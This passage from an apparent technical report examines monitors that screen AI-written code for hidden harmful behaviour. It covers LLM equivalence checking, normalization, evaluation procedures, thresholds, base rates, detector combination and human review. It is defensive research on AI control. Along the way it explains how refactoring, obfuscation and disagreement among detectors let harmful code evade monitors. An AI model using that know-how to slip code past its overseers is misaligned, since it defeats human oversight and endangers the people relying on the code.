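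Short programs with small edits are no longer a hard test, since Qwen3-235B came close to a perfect score and is not one of the strongest models of 2026. But a model can answer yes or no correctly without finding the reason. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7% of the pairs correctly, yet when the programs behaved differently, it named the edit responsible in only 54.4% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B was the best at naming that edit, at 97.1%, but it could list all the edits in a valid order for only 39.3% of pairs. A monitor doesn't need to list every edit, but it does need to identify the one that changed the behavior so that a person reviewing an alarm knows where to look.

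Overall accuracy can also hide the fact that a model nearly always gives the same answer. GPT-4.1-nano recognized 99.3% of the pairs that differed but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones, so it would flag most harmless rewrites of trusted code.

Programs written by different people are still difficult to compare. On the easiest contest problems, o4-mini recognized 83.0% of equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs. On the hardest, it recognized 54.2% and wrongly accepted 33.3%. It was also more likely to call two programs equivalent if they had similar structure, even when they behaved differently. This is a problem for a reviewer that has to find one harmful change in an otherwise trusted program. Sun and colleagues also tested o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs, and its answers were inconsistent for 18% of them.

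Newer models correct some of these mistakes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 pairs that o4-mini had got wrong in at least two of three runs. Both got 19 right, but all three models got 24 wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the reference answers, because the researchers examined 72 of the 81 pairs by hand and found problems with the answers for 17.

### Checking a program against a rule

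Without a second program to compare against, a reviewer has to judge whether the code can break a rule. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested 14 models on this task, using single-file programs of less than 400 lines. The models had to say whether a stated property always held, such as that the program always finishes. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly judged 98.3% of the properties that held and 92.0% of those that did not.

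If those rates carried over to a monitor, it would raise 17 false alarms per 1,000 harmless programs and miss 80 of every 1,000 harmful ones. The rates would probably be worse in practice, because nobody had tried to disguise the violations and real projects are much longer. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, found 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines, while its accuracy on properties that held stayed stable.

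Another language model sorted 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44% of them, the reviewing model overlooked the unusual case that leads to the violation, and hidden behavior with a rare trigger depends on such a case. In another 27%, the model identified the problem in its reasoning and then explained it away. A monitor could catch some of these by recording every suspicious line the model mentions, separately from its verdict, and passing the list to a person or a second model.

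### Simplifying code before the model reads it

Normalization can remove some misleading clues before a learned reviewer reads the code. Risse and Böhme note that standardized names would neutralize some of their rewrites. Normalization would have reduced their classifiers' accuracy only slightly, since renaming and removing comments changed only about 1% of predictions from right to wrong. Adding comments changed more, up to 11.5% for one classifier, and deleting all comments would have prevented this.

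Removing names and comments makes it harder for a reviewer to understand what a program is for. A company that asked an AI model to write the program can avoid this problem by giving the reviewer its original request instead of the author's comments. It could also run the reviewer twice, with and without the comments, and look more closely at the code if the verdicts differ.

Fixed rules can't undo changes that their designers did not expect, so a language model might do the simplifying instead. Zhu and colleagues tested this by telling the GPT-5.6 Sol agent what kind of change a project had gone through and letting it reverse the change. On fixed rewrites, the agent's success rose by 25.9 points. This gain is larger than the average loss those rewrites caused in the main test, so this test probably concentrated on cases where the damage was greater. On ordinary refactoring, the agent's success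 rose by only 3.5 points and stayed 30.1 points below the result for the original code. Refactored code looks like any other code, so it contains few clues about what to reverse.

A language model may also change a program's behavior while simplifying it, as the models that Dristi and Dwyer tested often did. If the simplified version omits a branch that runs only on one rare input, the reviewer won't see the code it was meant to find, and ordinary tests probably won't reveal the omission. A monitor should therefore review the original as well and raise an alarm if either version looks harmful, though this will produce more false alarms.

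PyGuard, the detector for malicious Python packages, avoids this risk because its language model describes sequences of actions and doesn't produce a new program. Simplifying obfuscated code also doesn't always help. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites research in which obfuscation made language models worse at finding vulnerabilities in some cases and better in others, depending on which surface features it changed. So simplifying the code can remove features that would have helped a model find a problem, which is another reason to keep the original.

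### Making the model support its verdict

A simpler measure is to have the model reason step by step before it answers. In tests by Saghatchian and colleagues, Qwen3-235B named the responsible edit in 93.5% of cases when it did this, up from 43.5%. With five edits per program, the share rose from 18.2% to 91.3%. But the benefit depends on the model and the task. On *EquiBench*, the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.0% to 62.5%.

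A model reasoning in free text can still make unsupported claims, like the assumption about "format" in the Django example. The method in *Agentic Code Reasoning* requires the model to trace definitions through the files and justify each claim about what the code does. In the Django example, this led the model to the function defined in the file itself. The method is mainly used to compare two fixes for the same bug. People who write fixes normally have no reason to mislead a reviewer, so anyone building a monitor would need to test the method on disguised code.

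The model may also reach a verdict before it has enough evidence. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) uses fixed rules, rather than the model's judgment, to determine whether the collected evidence supports a verdict. These rules would keep a model from explaining away a recorded problem, provided they treat the problem as unresolved until other evidence settles it. They can't help if the model never records the problem.

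*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses formal methods to check the model's explanation. To accept two programs as equivalent, the checker requires every variable still in use at the end of one program to have an equivalent in the other. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, so a program that keeps a running total and one that keeps a running average could print the same results and still fail the check. A monitor that used this check would raise false alarms in such cases.

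### Pairing a model with static analysis or execution

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can point a model to places it would otherwise overlook. An experiment in *EquiBench* suggests that this could work. The researchers made two altered versions of a program, each missing a different command that made parallel parts of the program wait for each other. The model o3-mini wrongly judged both versions equivalent to the original. After a hint that such commands were missing, it judged both correctly and explained the error. But the researchers already knew where the problem was. An automatic tool would produce many irrelevant hints, and a model might dismiss the important one along with them.

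The most useful hints for a monitor describe the code's effects. For instance, data-flow tracking could identify which network calls receive data from the staff list, and the model could then judge whether the program's purpose calls for that. Tracking doesn't depend on names or comments, but the model is better suited to the second step because it's hard to write a fixed rule for what a payroll program should send.

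A monitor can test a suspected flaw by having its model generate an input that should trigger it, then running the program on that input. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were inputs that triggered no flaw, which a single run can reveal. The test can therefore discard many false alarms automatically. An input that does trigger the flaw is strong evidence, however the code is written.

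An input that fails to trigger harmful behavior proves much less than one that succeeds, because the behavior may have a different trigger. A monitor that ignored every suspicion it couldn't confirm would miss more after refactoring, because refactoring also made it harder for agents to find working inputs. Fuzzing can help find them because it doesn't depend on understanding the code. A language model could then sort the suspicious behaviors that a fuzzing tool such as ROSA leaves for a person to review, though it might also dismiss one that is actually harmful.

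### Training on varied rewrites

Training a classifier on one kind of rewrite doesn't prepare it for another, so Risse and Böhme also trained on a random mixture of rewrites. For each test, they left one kind out of the mixture and applied it to the test functions. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, more than training on a single different rewrite but less than training on the rewrite used in the test. Some of the rewrites were similar, such as different ways of adding comments, so the partial recovery may overstate how well the training would work against a new kind of rewrite.

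Training on equivalence itself shows a similar pattern. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) trained a model through self-play, in which models learn from problems they generate themselves. On *EquiBench*, the trained model improved most on renamed programs and on different solutions to the same problem. The paper's explanation is that the training taught the model to notice differences in high-level behavior. Builders of a monitor should therefore expect the largest gains on code that resembles the training problems, and should test the monitor on kinds of rewrites they left out of training.

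Language models can supply far more varied training examples than a fixed list of rewrites, but each example needs a correct label. If a rewrite accidentally repairs a flaw but the example keeps its old label, the classifier learns to flag harmless code. Zhu and colleagues guarded against this in their tests by running the known crashing input on every rewritten project. Monitor builders can do the same with harmful programs whose triggers they know. Harmless programs have no such input, and a test suite can miss a change in behavior that appears only in a rare case.

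## Testing a monitor and setting its threshold

Anyone who relies on a code monitor needs to know what share of harmful programs it catches and what share of harmless programs it flags. Rewriting the code can change both rates, so testers have to measure them on original and rewritten programs.

### The test procedure

1. Collect harmless and harmful programs. The harmless ones should come from the same source as the code the monitor will check, and testers should know an input that triggers the behavior of each harmful one.
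2. Rewrite the programs in both groups.
3. Run every rewrite. Discard harmless programs that now behave differently and harmful programs that no longer do any harm when triggered.
4. Have the monitor score each program before and after the rewrite, with the same settings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with kinds of rewrite that the monitor's designers never saw.

Testing a monitor takes many programs. If it flags none of 3,000 harmless programs, testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. If it catches all 30 harmful programs in a test, it could still miss almost 10% of such programs in use. These figures assume that the programs are independent examples, which rewrites of the same program are not.

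The harmless group may also contain harmful cases that nobody has noticed. The developers of BPlag, a behavioral detector, went through the scores by hand and removed known misconduct before adding their own disguised copies. Otherwise, detecting a real copy would have counted as a false alarm.

Testers should rewrite the harmless programs too, because a monitor may react to the style of the rewriting tool. If only the harmful programs were rewritten, such a monitor would score very well without detecting any harmful behavior.

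No test can cover every combination of rewrites. Cheers and colleagues had 14 kinds of disguise, which allow 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 combinations. Testing every combination on their 575 programs, with five variants at each of six intensities, would have required more than 282 million variants. They instead tested each disguise alone, random selections, and all 14 together. People testing a monitor could also search for the combination that lowers its scores most, since an attacker may do the same.

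The third step matters more for monitors than for plagiarism detectors. Cheers and colleagues did not make sure that their variants worked, and they argue that broken programs add realism because a novice may also break a copied program. A teacher still wants to catch that student, but if a rewrite leaves a harmful program unable to do harm, a monitor that lets it through has not missed anything. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100 rewritten harmful programs. If all 60 still work but 20 of the other 40 do not, the monitor caught 60 of the 80 working programs, or 75%.

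Ordinary functional tests can't replace the known trigger. In *Criminal Minds*, Maisch and colleagues ran 23 functional tests on each student's program. That is enough to tell whether a game still works, but a test suite like this would probably never trigger behavior that depends on one rare input.

For the fourth step, the score before the rewrite is not always 100%. *Academic Source Code Plagiarism Detection by Measuring Program Behavioural Similarity* notes that most detectors take shortcuts and may give less than 100% even when they compare a program with itself. The researchers therefore used the original program's score when compared with itself as the baseline for measuring each drop. Otherwise, a tester would blame the rewrite for an error that was already there.

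### Bias from familiar disguises

Researchers usually use software to disguise test code, and they often take the list of changes from the same literature that the defense's designers used. Maisch and colleagues call such tests "inherently biased" because the disguises derive from the attacks that the defenses are meant to counter. Their examples include the automatic refactoring from their own study of Nocte.

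The size of the bias depends on how many real rewrites fall outside the list. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of programs with listed changes and 30% of the others. A test that uses only listed changes gives a catch rate of 95%. If half of all real rewrites are off the list, the true rate is 62.5%. If the program's author has learned that unlisted changes work better and uses only those, it is 30%. Testers should give a separate result for each kind of rewrite, because an average depends on how common each kind is, which nobody knows in advance.

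Test results can change greatly when code is disguised in an unfamiliar way. For example, token normalization worked very well against dead code in Java but did not help against refactoring, so testing it only on dead code would have made the problem look solved.

Tests with familiar disguises are still useful. Maisch and colleagues point out that an automatic disguise tool works the same way for every user, so its output may be enough to test a defense against that tool. But such tests provide little evidence of whether the defense would work against an author who can choose other changes.

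The fifth step of the procedure reduces the bias if the people who create the new rewrites don't know how the monitor works. They could use current language models, or the 35 disguised programs that Maisch and colleagues have published. Once the designers have used the rewrites the monitor missed to repair it, the testers need new ones.

### What the measures show and hide

A small invented example shows how the common measures work. A monitor gives these scores to eight harmless programs and eight rewritten harmful ones:

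```
harmless:   5  10  10  15  15  20  20  60
harmful:   12  55  65  70  70  75  80  90
```

The medians are 15 and 70, so the separation, which is the difference between them, is 55 points.

The gap between interquartile ranges is the score that three quarters of the harmful programs exceed minus the score that three quarters of the harmless programs stay below. Here it is 60 − 20, or 40 points. A gap above zero means that the top-scoring three quarters of the harmful programs all score higher than the lowest-scoring three quarters of the harmless ones.

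The gap can show a problem that isn't visible in the medians. When Sağlam and Schmid tested merging on GPT-4's rewrites of the first C++ set, the separation improved slightly, from 9.9 to 10.3 points. But the gap fell from −5.9 to −9.0, because merging raised the higher scores of unrelated programs more than the lower scores of the copies.

But the gap leaves out a quarter of each group. In *Criminal Minds*, the gaps for the students' copies were large, 51.5 points at one university and 35.3 at the other, but three of the 35 copies scored lower than the most similar pair of independently written programs. In the invented example, the harmful program that scores 12 could score 0 without changing the separation or the gap.

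Another measure is the number of misranked pairs, which the BPlag researchers counted at the cut that caused the fewest errors. In the example, which has single programs instead of pairs, a cut at 40 causes two errors, the fewest possible. It misses the harmful program at 12 and flags the harmless one at 60.

This count is too optimistic because nobody knows the best threshold in advance. The BPlag evaluation even used a new threshold for each level and intensity of disguise, which a working monitor can't do because its operators don't know how heavily someone has disguised a program.

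The error count also gives misses and false alarms equal weight. When harmful programs are rare, the threshold with the fewest errors may therefore flag nothing. Sherlock-Sydney, a detector that compares text, made 582 errors per 600 disguised copies at full intensity, while a detector that never flagged anything would have made 600.

Researchers often compare copies' scores with and without a defense using Cliff's delta, which reflects how often a random score from one group is higher than one from the other. This can understate an improvement because it doesn't compare each copy with itself. For example, merging raised the median similarity of GPT-4's social network rewrites from 54.6% to 74.0%, but delta was only 0.21, which Sağlam and Schmid classify as small. The rewrites' scores varied so much that many scores without merging were still higher than many scores with it.

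Delta can also make a weak defense look strong. For board games with inserted dead code, merging had a delta of 0.545, which counts as large. The copies' scores rose, but their median was still only 8 points above that of unrelated games. Testers checking whether a monitor can tell harmful from harmless programs should calculate delta between those two groups.

Cheers and colleagues also measured how many edits it takes to lower the similarity score by one point. If n edits reduce the score from 100 to s, the measure is

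> n / (100 − s)

More edits per percentage point lost suggests a more robust detector, but the figure depends heavily on which edits the testers choose. Suppose they rename 80 variables and change 20 loops, and the score of a detector that ignores names falls from 100% to 80%. That is 100 edits for a 20-point drop, or five edits per point. An author who changes only the loops gets the same drop with 20 edits, or one edit per point.

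Cheers and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers across different sets of programs. They also note that the number isn't constant, because further edits have less effect once the score is low. If a score doesn't fall at all, the formula divides by zero, so the average excludes the detector's best results. The measure is least useful when the author is an AI, which can make a hundred more edits with almost no effort.

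### Choosing a threshold

Sağlam and Schmid call evaluating detectors with a fixed threshold "fundamentally flawed", partly because researchers can choose one that favors their own tool. A threshold also reduces each score to a yes or no. With a threshold of 50%, a copy that scores 51% counts the same as one that scores 99%, although a small further change would bring the first below the threshold.

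*Identifying Plagiarised Programming Assignments with Detection Tool Consensus* (Cheers, Lin and Yan, 2023) lists thresholds from 19% to 100% that researchers have used with one tool, JPlag. One group justified its 30% threshold by citing the lowest score in its data, which it knew in advance.

This is a good argument about how to compare detectors, but the operators of a monitor in use still have to decide what to do with each program. Even a teacher working through a ranked list sets a threshold by choosing where to stop. The operators can't wait for a complete list, because new code keeps arriving.

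Setting the threshold using only harmless programs can avoid much of the bias. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 changes a day and reviewers have time for 50 alarms. If nearly all changes are harmless, the threshold should be the score that 0.5% of harmless programs exceed. In a sample of 2,000 harmless programs, the ten highest scores would be above it.

The testers then keep this threshold and measure how many harmful programs score above it, separately for each kind of rewrite. The threshold can't be tuned to the harmful programs, because the testers set it without using them. The testers also need a second sample of harmless programs to check the false-alarm rate, because ten programs give only a rough estimate.

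One threshold is unlikely to suit all code. Cheers and colleagues expect simple first-year assignments to resemble each other more than third-year assignments do, because third-year students have a broader range of skills. A monitor could likewise need separate thresholds for short scripts and large libraries, and new ones whenever a different AI model starts writing the code.

### When harmful code is rare

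When harmful changes are rare, a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful changes and flags 1% of harmless ones. It finds 8 harmful changes and raises about 100 false alarms, so 8 of about 108 alarms are correct.

In general, if b is the share of changes that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

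> d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table shows what happens if rewriting cuts the detection rate in half, and how much a lower false-alarm rate would help.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful changes found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8 | about 100 | 7.4% |
| 40% | 1% | 4 | about 100 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | about 10 | 44% |
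| 40% | 0.1% | 4 | about 10 | 29% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, rewriting reduces the total number of alarms only from about 108 to 104. The number of false alarms varies by about ten between batches of this size by chance, so the operators would not notice that the monitor had become half as effective. They can detect this by regularly adding rewritten harmful programs to the stream, at a point where nothing will run them, and counting how many the monitor flags.

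A monitor can be useful even when few of its alarms are correct. If a review costs $50 and prevents $100,000 of damage whenever the code is harmful, reviewing every alarm saves money as long as more than one in 2,000 is correct. Even the monitor in the second row is far above that. Reviewers' time is often the tighter limit, since 108 alarms at ten minutes each take 18 hours.

### Combining detectors

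A second detector can catch some of what the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 30% of harmful programs and their errors are independent, 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they miss the same programs, 30% still get past both. The share could be below 9% if each detector is strong where the other is weak.

The operators also have to decide whether an alarm from one of the two detectors is enough or both must raise one. The table applies each rule to the same 10,000 changes, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each detector.

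| Errors of the two detectors | Rule | Harmful changes found (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either detector flags the change | 9.1 | about 199 |
| Independent | Both detectors flag the change | 4.9 | about 1 |
| Identical | Either rule | 7 | about 100 |

Rewriting code tends to make different detectors' errors less independent. A change that breaks up token sequences can lower the scores of JPlag, Sim and MOSS together, so three token-based detectors may offer little more protection than one. Asking the same language model several times has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues found that repeated attempts barely reduced the effect of refactoring. Testers who combine two detectors should count how many rewritten programs both miss, even if the detectors' errors are independent on ordinary code.

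Cheers and colleagues (2023) combined three detectors: JPlag, which compares tokens; a simple tool that compares dependence graphs; and BPlag, which compares behavior. They checked assignments from two courses against GitHub projects that some students had copied from. The table shows the results for the course with nine known cases among 84 assignments. Each detector selected either its highest scores or all scores above a threshold.

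| Scores selected | JPlag alone | At least two detectors agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 8 found, 2 false alarms | 7 found, 2 false alarms | 6 found, no false alarms |
| Top 20 | 9 found, 11 false alarms | 9 found, 5 false alarms | 9 found, 1 false alarm |
| Above 45% | 9 found, 5 false alarms | 9 found, 12 false alarms | 9 found, 3 false alarms |
| Above 60% | 7 found, 1 false alarm | 9 found, 2 false alarms | 5 found, no false alarms |

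Requiring all three detectors to agree worked well when each could select many candidates. But the second row exaggerates the benefit because there were only nine real cases, so any single detector that must select 20 will produce at least 11 false alarms, even if its ranking is perfect. At a 45% threshold, requiring agreement produced two fewer false alarms than JPlag.

The detectors also need separate thresholds. In the other course, a threshold of 40% produced 3 false alarms from JPlag, 1,040 from BPlag and 2,777 from the graph tool, because BPlag and the graph tool generally give higher scores. Requiring any two detectors to agree still left 438 false alarms.

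The study is small, with only 14 known cases across both courses. Teachers had found these cases with JPlag's help, which probably favors JPlag in the comparison. Some of the false alarms may be real copying, since Cheers and colleagues thought several deserved an investigation.

Most of the copies that the three-detector rule missed were disguised, and typically one detector had given them a low score. This is a serious drawback for a monitor, because an author has to evade only one of the three detectors. If one alarm is enough to flag code, the author has to evade all three, but reviewers have more alarms to check. A monitor could use the three-detector rule to block code automatically and send a person any code that only one detector flags.

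### What human review adds

Maisch and colleagues consider human inspection essential because a similarity score doesn't reveal intent or context. Sağlam and Schmid see value in dividing the work, with software finding similar structures among many programs and people then quickly recognizing differences in meaning.

Reviewers may also notice a disguise that software misses. Programs full of inserted statements look odd and are unusually long. Sağlam and Schmid report that GPT-4's rewrites are harder to spot because the changes vary and can look like a person's work. Human review may therefore help least with the rewrites that are also hardest for software to catch.

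In the courses that Cheers and colleagues studied, several students had copied the same GitHub project, and JPlag scored their assignments as about 30% to 50% similar to each other. Reviewers could see a resemblance but weren't confident enough to report the students on that evidence. They could prove the copying only after an extensive search with a purpose-built web crawler found the original project.

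A monitor should therefore give its reviewers evidence along with a score. If new code resembles a known harmful program, they need to see the matching passages side by side. If there is no known original, an input that triggers the behavior would be the most convincing evidence, and a record of where sensitive data goes would also help.

None of these three studies measured how often reviewers make the wrong decision, but reviewers' errors lower the detection rate of the whole system. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful changes and reviewers recognize 75% of those, the system stops only 60%. Reviewers who see a dozen false alarms for every correct one may start to approve code too quickly. Operators can measure reviewers' errors with the same rewritten harmful programs they add to test the monitor, as long as the reviewers don't know which alarms are tests.
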